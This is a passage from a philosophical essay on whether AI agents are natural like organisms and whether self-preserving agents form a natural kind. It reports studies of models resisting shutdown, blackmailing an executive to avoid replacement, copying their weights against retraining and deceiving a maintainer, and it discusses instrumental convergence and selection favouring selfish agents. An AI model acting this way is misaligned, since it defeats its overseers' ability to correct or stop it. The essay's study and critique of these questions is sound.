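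| System | An individual? | Source of its activity? | Norms of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | No | Partly | No |

A language model does not meet the criterion of individuality because people create and maintain it. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through the system, the fixed network that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program is running. On norms, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that an external measure of error shaped the model, that nothing is at stake for it, and that models can often identify their mistakes when asked but otherwise continue without addressing them.

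The middle verdict is milder because a model can partly redirect itself. It needs a prompt to start, but each piece of text it produces becomes part of its next input. Engineers increase this ability by adding memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and other agents to work with. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes he leaves himself.

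Sami's self-description is such a note, and the OpenLife agents do better than a bare model on this condition. They wake on a schedule instead of waiting for a message, and they can now change the schedule. Norms remain a problem. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes between a system evaluating itself and having standards of its own. The OpenLife agents evaluate themselves by appraising the results of their actions in words and revising their policies accordingly. But they appraise with a model trained on human writing, and the researchers decided that an empty budget would count as death. A bacterium decays when it runs out of energy, whereas an agent that runs out of budget need not lose any files, and somebody could restart it by topping up the account.

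In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) bases a broader argument on the same difference. Jaeger holds that only systems that manufacture themselves are agents, and that algorithms don't manufacture themselves. In a cell, metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only because a membrane, itself made of fats and proteins, keeps the cell's internal chemistry within narrow limits. Each process constrains the others, and together they produce the whole system. A candle flame or a hurricane also uses energy to keep going, but it doesn't build internal structures that build further structures. An algorithm uses no energy to persist, and people can store, erase and reload it indefinitely without affecting how it performs.

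Jaeger also argues that an algorithm's goals always ultimately come from a person. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) draws a similar contrast, calling organisms "natural born autonomous" because nobody programs them or gives them goals. This is the weaker half of the case, because a bacterium didn't invent its tendency to swim towards food either. It inherited that tendency from ancestors shaped by natural selection. Once training ends, a model's tendencies are in its weights much as a bacterium's are in its genes, and the model can run without the training measure. The important difference between them is precariousness rather than the origin of their goals, since the bacterium must act on its tendencies to go on existing and the model need not.

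Jaeger then concludes that general intelligence is extremely unlikely to come from algorithms, but this doesn't follow from their failure to manufacture themselves. AI agents already carry out long and loosely specified work without making any of their own hardware, so that kind of competence evidently doesn't require self-manufacture.

### Does it spend energy to keep itself in existence?

In *Emergence Explained*, the computer scientist Russ Abbott calls an entity autonomous to the extent that it shapes how outside forces affect it. Many machines meet this definition, but natural autonomous entities also use at least some of the energy they consume to keep themselves in existence. In a hurricane, moist air rises and its vapor condenses, releasing heat that maintains the pressure difference that draws up more moist air. If the supply of energy stops, the hurricane dissipates. A typical machine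 doesn't need a flow of energy to hold it together, so a car stays intact when its tank is empty.

A server without power is likewise still a server. A data centre does spend energy on cooling, which protects its chips, so it meets the test to a small degree. Software is harder to assess. Abbott remarks that computer scientists treat software as if it ran for free, because something else pays for the energy and the program has no access to the cost. OpenLife's budget is an attempt to charge the agent for the energy it uses. Abbott also states that no artificial entity procures its own energy resources. Since he counts money as "frozen" energy, an agent that earned enough to pay for its electricity would be an exception, and the income that Masumori and colleagues report is a first step towards that.

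The test has the advantage that energy use is measurable, but its result depends on where people draw the boundary of the system. Abbott discusses the ship of Theseus, whose keepers replaced its planks one by one until none of the originals remained. The ship maintains itself only if the system includes its maintenance process. Abbott accepts that this larger system is natural, although people built it and keep it going. By the same reasoning, an AI agent together with its engineers and electricity supply is already natural, and so is a payroll program with its support staff. In both cases the people do most of the maintaining. Barandiaran and colleagues begin with individuality because, without it, almost any machine can pass the test if the boundary includes enough people.

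### Does the material matter?

Functionalists classify a system by what it does, regardless of what it is made of. Abbott illustrates this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a mousetrap, which is anything that reliably takes in live mice and gives back dead ones, whatever its mechanism. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that if mental states are defined by their role between inputs and outputs, as functionalists define them, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. If an AI agent detects that its funds are low, finds paid work, buys computing time and moves to a safer server, a functionalist will say that it is foraging and looking for shelter, and that it makes no difference that it runs on chips instead of cells.

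The biological side can agree that being made of chips does not in itself disqualify a machine, since Jaeger says that living and non-living matter differ in organisation and not in composition. The two sides disagree about which activities count. Functionalists of this kind look at how a system handles information and chooses actions, while Jaeger and Barandiaran also consider whether it produces and maintains itself. Jaeger accepts that a program can imitate self-production. A simulated cell, for example, may repair its simulated membrane perfectly, but it exists only as long as a real computer runs it, and it does nothing to maintain that computer.

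The functionalist description is usually enough to predict behaviour. An agent that copies itself to avoid deletion is just as hard to delete whether or not it makes its own chips, and developers can measure self-preservation in current models without answering the philosophical question. But Aristotle asked what sustains a thing and makes it what it is, and a description of its behaviour can leave that out.

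### What a machine would have to do

To pass the biological version of the test, a machine would have to obtain its own energy and use it to make and replace the parts it runs on, including whatever separates it from its surroundings. Its existence would also have to depend on continuing to do this, so that staying in operation would no longer be an instruction or a habit from training, but a condition of existing.

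Jaeger thinks that this would take a computer architecture that permits goals of its own, computing without a strict division between hardware and software, and far more adaptable materials. The second requirement seems too strong, because Boyd's asteroid robots could contain ordinary digital computers, provided that the robots also built the computers. Jaeger would object that software can affect the physical world only through equipment that somebody else provides, whereas a cell's own processes directly produce its enzymes. But if programs ran the factories that made the computers they run on, nobody else would be providing the equipment, even though making it would take more steps than a cell needs to make an enzyme.

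The ability to copy itself would not give a software agent its own source of activity. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, notes that viruses and bacteria both carry genetic information and can infect, but a virus is inert outside a living cell, while a bacterium processes energy for itself. Like the virus, an agent that copies itself onto other people's computers depends on a host to be active. Copying even makes the agent less precarious, because the more copies there are, the less its survival depends on what any one of them does.

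A machine that orders its own spare parts is a harder case, because every organism also depends on outside supplies. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes autonomy as closure under material openness. Matter and energy may come from outside, but the system must itself regenerate its constraints, the structures that channel its processes and keep it going. People have to get vitamin C from their food, and this doesn't make them artefacts. But an animal breaks its food down and builds its own tissues from the pieces, whereas a computer chip arrives already fully organised by the factory. A machine that ordered and fitted all its own parts would maintain itself in Aristotle's sense better than any present system, but it would still get its most important structures ready-made.

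The answer also comes in degrees. A patient with a pacemaker relies on one manufactured part while the rest of the body renews itself. A machine that made nearly everything it needed and bought only a few components would be much like that patient, while one that bought everything would be at the other extreme. This gradation supports Cooper's spectrum better than xenobots do, because it is based on how much of its own organisation a machine produces.

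A machine could score high on that scale without being intelligent. Hossaini notes that evolution produced agency in bacteria and slime moulds long before it produced intelligence. He argues that machines which sought energy and reproduced could spread like an invasive species even if they were far less intelligent than humans. He proposes engineering standards that would stop machines from harvesting energy directly from their environment, and energy audits of digital networks to detect machines that had started doing so.

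## Do self-preserving agents form a natural kind?

Bacteria, beavers and some AI agents all act to preserve themselves, although only the living ones build and renew the bodies they protect. A writer who calls AI agents as natural as bacteria may mean that this shared behaviour matters more than how they originated. If so, self-preserving agents would form a natural kind, as samples of gold do, and engineers could learn something about machines from what biologists know about survival in living things.

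A natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than the interests and actions of people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008). Zinc is a natural kind, but cars manufactured in Germany are not, because that grouping depends on what people care about.

### Artificial samples of natural kinds

In the term "natural kind", "natural" describes the grouping. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* says the members can be man-made, and gives synthetic elements as an example. One such element is technetium, named from the Greek for "artificial". In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev left a gap for this element, number 43, in his periodic table and predicted many of its properties. Carlo Perrier and Emilio Segrè confirmed its existence in 1937, when they found it in metal foil from a particle accelerator. Scientists later detected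 it in the light of red giant stars, and then in minute traces in uranium ore. Technetium atoms from a reactor have 43 protons and the same chemistry as those from a star.

Kinds that exist only because people made them are harder to judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the wholly synthetic element rutherfordium is a good candidate for a natural kind, but bismuth germanate, a synthetic compound used in particle detectors, is a less certain one. *Artefact Kinds Need Not Be Kinds of Artefacts* argues that being an artefact and belonging to an artefact kind are independent.

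AI agents are artificial in the contrast sense, but some of them may still form a natural kind. The test is whether the grouping supports generalisations that go beyond its definition. Self-preserving agents protect themselves by definition, so we would need to find something else they have in common, for example that agents that resist shutdown also hoard computing power.

### Essences and clusters

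On the strictest account, each natural kind has an essence, a property or set of properties shared by all its members and nothing else. The essence of technetium is having 43 protons. Essentialists usually add that there can be no smooth transition between kinds. For example, chlorine has 17 protons and argon has 18, and no atom falls between them.

If a natural kind must have clear boundaries, self-preserving agents do not form one. The models in the SurvAIval experiments differed widely in how often they preserved themselves, with no natural boundary between the self-preserving ones and the others. Biological species, long the standard example of natural kinds, don't meet this requirement either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Darwin showed that species change over time and have no clear boundaries. Many philosophers responded by loosening the requirements, which Thomas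 Reydon calls an "epistemological turn." On this looser view, a kind qualifies if it is useful for inference and explanation and corresponds in some way to how things are.

The philosopher Richard Boyd (not the essayist in The New Atlantis) developed the best-known of the looser accounts. On his view, a kind can be a **homeostatic property cluster**, a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Sunflowers usually have large yellow heads, tall stems and rough leaves because they share ancestors and interbreed, and a plant that lacks one of these features can still be a sunflower. Since a mechanism rather than coincidence keeps the features together, people have a reason to expect the same combination in the next sunflower.

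In *NK≠HPC*, Magnus quotes Hilary Kornblith's influential summary of the homeostatic property cluster account, in which the properties of a kind "work to maintain and reinforce each other" even when the surroundings change. Magnus argues that the popular version of the account differs from Boyd's own. Philosophers also disagree about whether every natural kind is a property cluster, but we can ask whether self-preserving agents are one without settling that.

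### Do the makers decide what kind a machine belongs to?

AI agents are artefacts, and many philosophers think that artefact kinds work differently from kinds such as gold. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, holds that makers' concepts determine what it takes to belong to an artefact kind. Something is a cup only if its maker intended to make a cup, had a substantive idea of what a cup is, and largely succeeded. A potter who leaves a gap in a cup has still made a cup, though a bad one, but a potter whose clay flies off the wheel into the wall has not.

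Thomasson says that a kind has natural boundaries if everyone could be ignorant of what makes something a member, and if everyone's beliefs about this could be badly wrong. Gold meets both conditions, but cups don't, because the people who make cups determine what counts as one. Makers therefore have a special authority over the kinds of things they make.

"Coding assistant" probably names an artefact kind in Thomasson's sense, but "self-preserving agent" often doesn't. She limits her account to terms that pick out artefacts as intended products, and she excludes "seconds", the trade word for faulty goods, because it picks them out by a feature that nobody intended. Self-preservation is also unintended when an agent resists shutdown against its developers' wishes. The OpenLife agents are an exception, since their makers organised them around persistence. Thomasson also allows that a kind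 can depend on minds for its existence and still have natural boundaries. Her example is mental states, which need minds to exist, although everyone might be wrong about what distinguishes one from another. Self-preserving AI agents could be a kind like that. They wouldn't exist without people, but their developers could be mistaken about what makes an agent self-preserving.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crawford Elder argues that many artefact kinds are as independent of minds as biological ones, because both are *copied kinds*. Their members share a characteristic shape or make-up, a function for which earlier members were copied, and a usual location. Cats inherit whiskers because whiskers helped earlier cats feel their way in the dark, and households acquire floor lamps because floor lamps gave light in other households. Elder concedes that neckties do not seem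 to qualify, because they have no such function.

Language models fit this description fairly well, since developers reuse designs that performed well. Self-preservation mostly doesn't fit it, because developers copied earlier models for their ability to write good code or answer questions. If those models also resisted shutdown, the resistance came along with the useful abilities. It would become a function in Elder's sense only if it helped explain why later copies exist.

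*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) gives the most detailed account of AI systems in particular. Ferrario argues that they form real kinds, against the traditional view that artefacts do not because there are no criteria for when two of them are the same or when one survives a change. He sorts AI systems by their technical function, such as predicting individual credit risk. Two systems of a kind count as the same if they perform the same function, are subject to the same trustworthiness criteria and maintain compatible levels of trustworthiness. A system can therefore remain the same even when retraining changes its physical and logical make-up.

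Self-preserving agents don't form a single kind in Ferrario's account, because systems of different kinds, such as a credit-scoring system and a travel-booking system, could resist shutdown. His criterion for whether a system remains the same one also gives an odd result for these agents. Ferrario treats retraining as part of what AI systems are and holds that a system can survive it, but a self-preserving agent may resist retraining to keep its goals. If trustworthiness in its setting includes accepting correction, an agent that successfully resists could stop being the same system, while one that accepts retraining would persist.

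### Instrumental convergence as the mechanism

Boyd's account remains the most promising for self-preserving agents, because it requires neither an essence nor an intention. The candidate cluster of properties is staying in operation, gathering resources and resisting changes of goal. The candidate mechanism is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones.

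The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their goals unless designers counteracted these tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent told to prove theorems and one told to sell shoes both do better if they stay switched on and have more computing power. Each also has a reason to protect its goal, since a future version with a different goal would stop working towards the present one. These are instrumental goals, which *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* defines as unprogrammed goals that help a system reach its programmed ones.

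The three properties could reinforce one another, as in Kornblith's summary. Resources help an agent stay in operation. An agent that stays in operation can defend its goal, and as long as the goal stays the same, the agent has a reason to keep operating and to acquire resources.

A small example shows how this reasoning can work without any knowledge of the agent's goals. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. Let *v*₀ be the value it places on shutdown and *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ the values it places on the other outcomes, all drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Running is better whenever the largest of *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ is greater than *v*₀. Ties have probability zero and each of the four values is equally likely to be the largest, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4 and running is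 better with probability 3/4. If the agent can choose among *n* outcomes by running, the probability that running is better is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is about 91% for ten outcomes.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and co-authors, proves much more general results. It shows that in environments with certain symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. The theorems are about agents that act optimally, and trained language models do not act optimally.

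Small changes to the example show which assumptions matter.

| What the agent faces | Probability that the path is better |
|---|---|
| It can choose among three outcomes on the path | 3/4 |
| It can also choose between two outcomes of shutdown | 3/5 |
| Chance selects one of the three outcomes with equal odds, and the distribution is symmetric | 1/2 |
| The three outcomes always have the same value as one another | 1/2 |

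The path's advantage comes from the agent's choice among outcomes that differ in value, not from survival itself. If shutdown offered three outcomes and staying on offered only one, for instance because the agent could choose its successor before it stopped, shutdown would be the better option with probability 3/4 by the same calculation.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a similar conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked which choices would tend to be rational for an agent with random desires. He found biases towards choices that allow more choices later, choices that leave less to chance, and choices that preserve the agent's present desires. He found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. In his view, the results give at best weak support to Bostrom's conclusion that superintelligent machines would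 probably lead to catastrophe.

Gallow's criticism weakens the case for the cluster but doesn't refute it. Of the three properties, only resistance to changes of goal has general support. Self-preservation and resource acquisition follow where they keep the agent's options open, as they usually do for an agent with a long task in a world that runs on money and electricity. The cluster would then depend on the agent's circumstances as well as its rationality. Boyd's account allows for this, since the features of a species also depend partly on where it lives.

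Random desires are a poor model of real agents because developers train agents for particular purposes, and the training can raise or lower the value of shutdown to the agent. An agent whose only goal is to answer the current question within a minute has little reason to secure electricity for next year. An agent that wants above all to remain under human control may have no reason to resist shutdown, however capable it is.

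Instrumental convergence is a fact about which means would serve an agent's ends, so it doesn't cause anything by itself. It can hold a cluster of traits together only if agents work out that these means serve their ends, or if training rewards behaviour that fits this pattern. Whether either happens in existing systems is an empirical question.

### What tests of language models have found

Self-preserving behaviour was common in the SurvAIval tests but varied greatly between models, and two studies from 2025 found the same pattern. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, gave models simple tasks and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. They counted how often the models interfered with the shutdown to finish the tasks. Several models,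 including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to. The rate reached 97% in some conditions but varied greatly with the wording and position of the instructions.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models in the role of an email agent at a fictional company. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had deliberately left the agent few other ways to protect its position, so these rates are little evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use. When a version of the test asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and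 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested.

Most of this evidence concerns one property at a time, whereas a cluster requires several to occur together. An older experiment offers evidence of two together. *Against Coercion* reports results that Greenblatt and colleagues obtained in 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, which had learned that it would be trained in a way that conflicted with its existing values. In its written reasoning, the model expressed concern that the training would change those values. In one setting it also tried to copy its own weights in 35–80% of cases, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about the new training. The model therefore tried both to protect its goals and to preserve a copy of itself. However, one model is too few to establish a kind, and the experiment did not measure whether the model also sought resources.

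Instrumental behaviour can also occur with no sign of self-preservation. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* describes a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. It did this in pursuit of its assigned goal, and its own survival was not at stake. An agent can therefore be very good at finding ways to achieve its goals without showing the combination of drives that Omohundro predicted.

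A better test would measure all three properties in many models and check whether a model's score on one predicts its scores on the others. It would also need to vary the suspected mechanism, for example by giving the same model longer or shorter tasks. If the cluster is real and instrumental convergence causes it, all three properties should strengthen as tasks get longer and shutdown would interfere more with the goal.

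### Imitation and misunderstanding

Some of the behaviour may have a simpler cause. A model told both to finish its task and to allow a shutdown has conflicting instructions, and it may prioritise the wrong one. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an early version of Palisade's test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the model stopped interfering. This explanation fits that model well in that setting, but it cannot account for every result, since Schlatter and colleagues still found interference in some models after making the instruction explicit.

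Another possibility is that the models imitate people. They learn from human writing, which is full of characters who fight for their lives and fictional computers that refuse to shut down. A model placed in a story about its own replacement may continue the story in a familiar way. The results from Schlatter and colleagues give this explanation some support, because their prompts had more effect when they presented the shutdown as a matter of survival. But a model that valued its survival might respond to the same wording.

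Evidence from inside the models has not settled the matter either. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) examined an internal workspace in Claude models and detected representations of "threat", "survival" and "power preservation" when the models received notice of an imminent shutdown. Maria Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* cites this as proof that advanced systems treat their own continuity as a core preference, which overstates the finding. A model would probably need the same concepts to follow a thriller, so their presence shows that it understands what shutdown means for a character in its position, but not whether it wants to avoid shutdown.

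Sekatskaya has a better argument against dismissing the behaviour as imitation. She says that critics who call language models mere text predictors confuse the training objective with the mechanism that achieves it. Predicting what a determined planner would write may require something that works like planning. Imitation therefore doesn't rule out instrumental reasoning, and an agent that began by copying fictional machines could go on to pursue their goals effectively.

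The cause still matters to whether these agents form a natural kind. If the properties occur together because they do so in stories, then human writing maintains the cluster, and different training text could break it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses roughly similar kinds. A belief that a bank will fail can cause a run on the bank, and Ian Hacking described "interactive" human kinds that people's beliefs help to create. Omohundro, like Mendeleev, described the properties before anyone had a sample. Mendeleev's prediction could not affect how technetium behaves, but decades of writing about machines that resist shutdown are now part of what such machines learn from.

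If some models preserve themselves because of instrumental reasoning, others because of imitation, and still others because they are confused about their instructions, "self-preserving agent" may be like "jade". Jade looks like one kind of mineral, but people use the name for two, each of which can be a natural kind even though jade is not.

Bacteria also preserve themselves and gather resources, but they have no plans to protect. Natural selection explains why these two properties occur together in them. If the mechanism defines the kind, an AI agent that preserves itself because of its reasoning belongs to a different kind from a bacterium, even where the two behave alike.

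### Can one kind include cells, companies and computers?

One reply is that what a thing does can define a kind, whatever the mechanism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives predators as an example of such a functional kind. Jaguars, rattlesnakes and storks have very different bodies, yet ecologists explain a good deal by grouping them together. Philosophers disagree about whether functional kinds are natural kinds. Even if they are, they support a narrower range of inferences. If we know that an animal is a predator, we can infer something about its effect on other animals, but not whether it has feathers.

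Christian List applies similar reasoning to agency. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* reports that he defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. He holds that biological, social and electronic "hardware" can all realise agency. On this view, companies and courts count as agents because nobody can make sense of their behaviour without treating them as goal-directed. List's definition does not mention self-preservation, and a committee that exists to complete one task and then dissolve itself could satisfy it.

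Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also do not require life or consciousness for agency. On their model, an agent's actions and goals always depend on its environment, its repertoire of possible responses, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual. They judged that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but thought that combining existing agent designs with other modules might produce one. A single-celled organism regulates itself, but its response to light seems to depend entirely on the dispositions of its kind, so they deny that its behaviour is its own in the way an agent's is. Under the biological conditions for agency, however, a bacterium does count as an agent.

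These definitions group the same things differently, and John Dupré's "promiscuous realism", the view that the world has many real divisions that serve different interests, would allow several of them to be correct. Gardeners and botanists, for example, both classify lilies, and their classifications overlap but don't match. Dupré's view could allow a kind of self-preserving things that includes bacteria and AI agents, perhaps for someone who studies how hard things are to get rid of. It would not make that grouping more fundamental than those that separate bacteria from AI agents.

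Sekatskaya gives self-preservation a much larger role. *Against Coercion*, dated November 2026, proposes five criteria for digital agency:

1. self-preservation, a basic drive to track and protect continued operation;
2. the ability to start actions without a prompt;
3. psychological continuity, which carries beliefs, intentions and dispositions across time;
4. weak responsiveness to reasons, meaning that the agent can recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise in at least some circumstances and act on it;
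5. a stable personality frame, which keeps the agent's core preferences and higher goals consistent as it changes.

In her view, current reasoning models are "emergent" agents because they already meet the criteria of self-preservation and weak responsiveness to reasons. Future systems could be full agents if they also had continuity and a stable personality. Her criteria, like List's definition, don't require an agent to be made of any particular material.

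Self-preservation probably does not belong on the list of criteria for agency. Sekatskaya argues that a system with long-term goals must track its own continued operation in order to achieve them. But that makes self-preservation a likely consequence of having such goals, not a guaranteed one. People who decide to give their lives for a cause are still agents. An AI system that planned over months and accepted shutdown whenever its operators asked would fail the criterion, even if it planned as well as a system that resisted. Requiring self-preservation would therefore exclude by definition the kind of agent that many developers are trying to build.

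It is also unclear what such an agent preserves. Sekatskaya follows Beckmann and Butlin in treating the "virtual instance", the system as it exists within a single conversation, as the most coherent subject. But much of her evidence concerns attempts to save a model's weights. A conversation can end while the weights remain intact, so saving the weights doesn't keep the instance going. A model that copied its weights might be acting more like a parent than like an animal escaping a predator, which makes the comparison with ordinary self-preservation less exact.

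Her own comparison of animals with language models counts against a single kind that covers both. In animals, she notes, the ability to reason always comes with the ability to start an action, because their ancestors needed to find food and avoid predators long before they could reason in complex ways. A language model can reason at length and still do nothing until somebody sends it a message. She concludes that the link between the two abilities is an accident of evolution. On Boyd's account, evolution holds together a cluster of properties in animals that can occur separately in machines, so animal behavior is a weak guide to how AI agents will behave.

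### What kind membership would and would not allow people to infer

If further tests did establish the cluster, a developer who found that a new agent resisted retraining would have reason to check how it handled money and computing power before anything went wrong. Knowing the mechanism would also help developers decide what to change, such as the length of an agent's tasks or the value it places on finishing them. At present, models differ too much for anyone to safely infer how one will behave from tests on another.

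Belonging to a natural kind would not make any particular agent's resistance inevitable, because the kind is a cluster of properties that allows exceptions, and people control much of what maintains the cluster. The agents' origin would also still be artificial in the contrast sense, like that of technetium made in a reactor.

If self-preserving agents formed a natural kind, that would not give anyone a reason to defer to them or approve of their goals. Hospitals use a form of technetium in millions of scans a year. Because it is a natural kind, every dose decays at a predictable rate, and hospitals rely on this both to do the scans and to decide how much shielding staff need from the radiation.

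## Is the development of AI a case of natural selection?

Bacteria protect themselves because natural selection eliminated those that didn't. Some writers think the same process now acts on AI systems. If so, that is another reason to expect AI systems to preserve themselves, whatever they reason about or imitate. AI would also be natural in a more interesting sense than the continuity argument could establish, because the process that shaped beavers would be shaping it too.

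### Lewontin's three conditions

Both sides of this debate use a definition of natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave in 1970. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, present it as three conditions, which are individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ in their traits.
2. Differential reproduction: members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
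3. Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that make this difference.

The conditions for natural selection don't require genes or cells, and Darwin applied the idea to languages. In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary for general readers, Boudry (2025) agrees that AI systems meet all three conditions. GPT, Claude and Gemini differ from one another, GPT-3 led to GPT-3.5, and some models stay on the market while others disappear.

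Of the conditions for natural selection, inheritance is the one AI development fits least well. A model adapted from an older one inherits its weights, but a model trained from scratch inherits only designs, data and methods, often from several companies. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes current systems as having "persistence without descent", since developers retrain and update them and keep the improvements. An updated model could count as the old model's offspring or as the same model after a change.

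Where the conditions do hold, a small advantage adds up quickly. Suppose two variants of an AI agent are in use, and one gains 10% more copies per week than its rival. If its initial share of the population is *p* and its relative growth factor is *w*, its share after *t* weeks is

*p w*ᵗ / (*p w*ᵗ + 1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.01 and *w* = 1.1, the ratio between the variants goes from 1:99 to about 117:99 in 50 weeks, so the faster variant makes up about 54% of the population. After 100 weeks it makes up more than 99%. The formula is the same whether the variant spreads because customers prefer it or because it copies itself onto other people's servers.

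### Why selection might favour selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the best-known case for worrying about natural selection among AIs. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, with little regard for human interests, even if nobody designs them that way.

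Hendrycks imagines a careful company telling its agent not to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent is less constrained, so it will sometimes do better, and competitors will copy it. In his scenario, companies also drop human oversight to save money once an agent has worked well for months. Agents that persuade their overseers never to switch them off stay in use longer, as do agents embedded in power grids or financial systems. Once AI systems design their successors, many generations could pass within minutes, and the original designers' intentions would matter less and less.

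Evolution also produces cooperation, such as between relatives or between partners who return favours, but Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms would protect people from AI systems far more capable than they are. He also argues that a few responsible developers wouldn't be enough, because less scrupulous agents would outcompete theirs. He contrasts this with a story about a fictional company, OpenMind, whose well-intentioned researchers dominate the market and shape nearly all advanced AI. He finds the story highly improbable, but it shows how much his argument depends on competition.

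The outcome also depends on what the competition rewards. Hendrycks allows that an agent might break the law only when the profits exceed the fines, in which case higher fines would remove its advantage. Although he thinks selection among AIs is natural, he proposes to counteract it by designing agents' motivations carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that reward cooperation.

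### Wild animals and domesticated ones

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a **Darwinian space**, whose dimensions are the ways evolution can be more or less typical of natural selection. For instance, empires compete and grow but have no clear offspring, and most computer viruses spread without mutating, so both are marginal cases. The table compares typical biological evolution with AI development on four of the dimensions that Boudry and Friederich discuss.

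| Dimension | Typical biological evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Mostly deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | Mostly from parents | Also from competitors and older systems |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

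Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as life in the wild does, since dogs vary, pass on their traits and reproduce at different rates. But breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and most breeds became meek. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates, and animals that escape human control become feral. By this criterion, AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw.

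In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection, which he says has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that this difference determines whether selection produces selfishness. They are right, because Hendrycks's first premise is plausible if "natural selection" includes breeding, but his second relies on what happens in the wild.

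The two variants also illustrate domestication. Suppose developers find and delete 20% of the faster variant's copies each week and leave the other variant alone. The faster variant's relative growth factor falls to 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so its share falls from 1% to about 0.002% after 50 weeks. Any weekly removal rate above about 9% would make its share decline. Lewontin's conditions still hold, but the developers have changed which variant spreads.

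A domesticated population can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Breeders can also change a population without meaning to, which Darwin called unconscious selection. Users who prefer answers that agree with them may be unintentionally selecting AI systems for flattery.

Boudry and Friederich argue that commercial competition needn't reward dangerous traits, because customers and regulators can make safety profitable. Competing airlines made flying safer, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They concede that general-purpose AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor or an aeroplane, and that engineers understand it less well. Unlike a plane crash, an agent's errors may also go unnoticed, in which case customers can't punish the developer for them.

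### Self-copying programs that nobody wrote

Domestication would end if AI systems began to reproduce without supervision. Researchers seeded Tierra and Avida, two well-known experiments in digital evolution, with hand-written programs that copied themselves, so neither experiment could show whether copying can start by itself. The experiments in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started from random code instead.

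Their main experiments used a simple programming language in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. They filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs, each of 64 random bytes. In each round, or epoch, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for a limited number of steps and split it again. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners. Nothing in the system rewarded copying or any other task.

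Stable self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. The researchers detected them by compressing the soup, which becomes much more compressible when it fills with copies of one program. One replicator was a palindrome that copied itself backwards onto its neighbour, so the copy came out identical. Replicators also arose without random mutation, and in other languages, including the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor. They did not appear in a minimal language called SUBLEQ, where even the shortest hand-written replicators are much longer.

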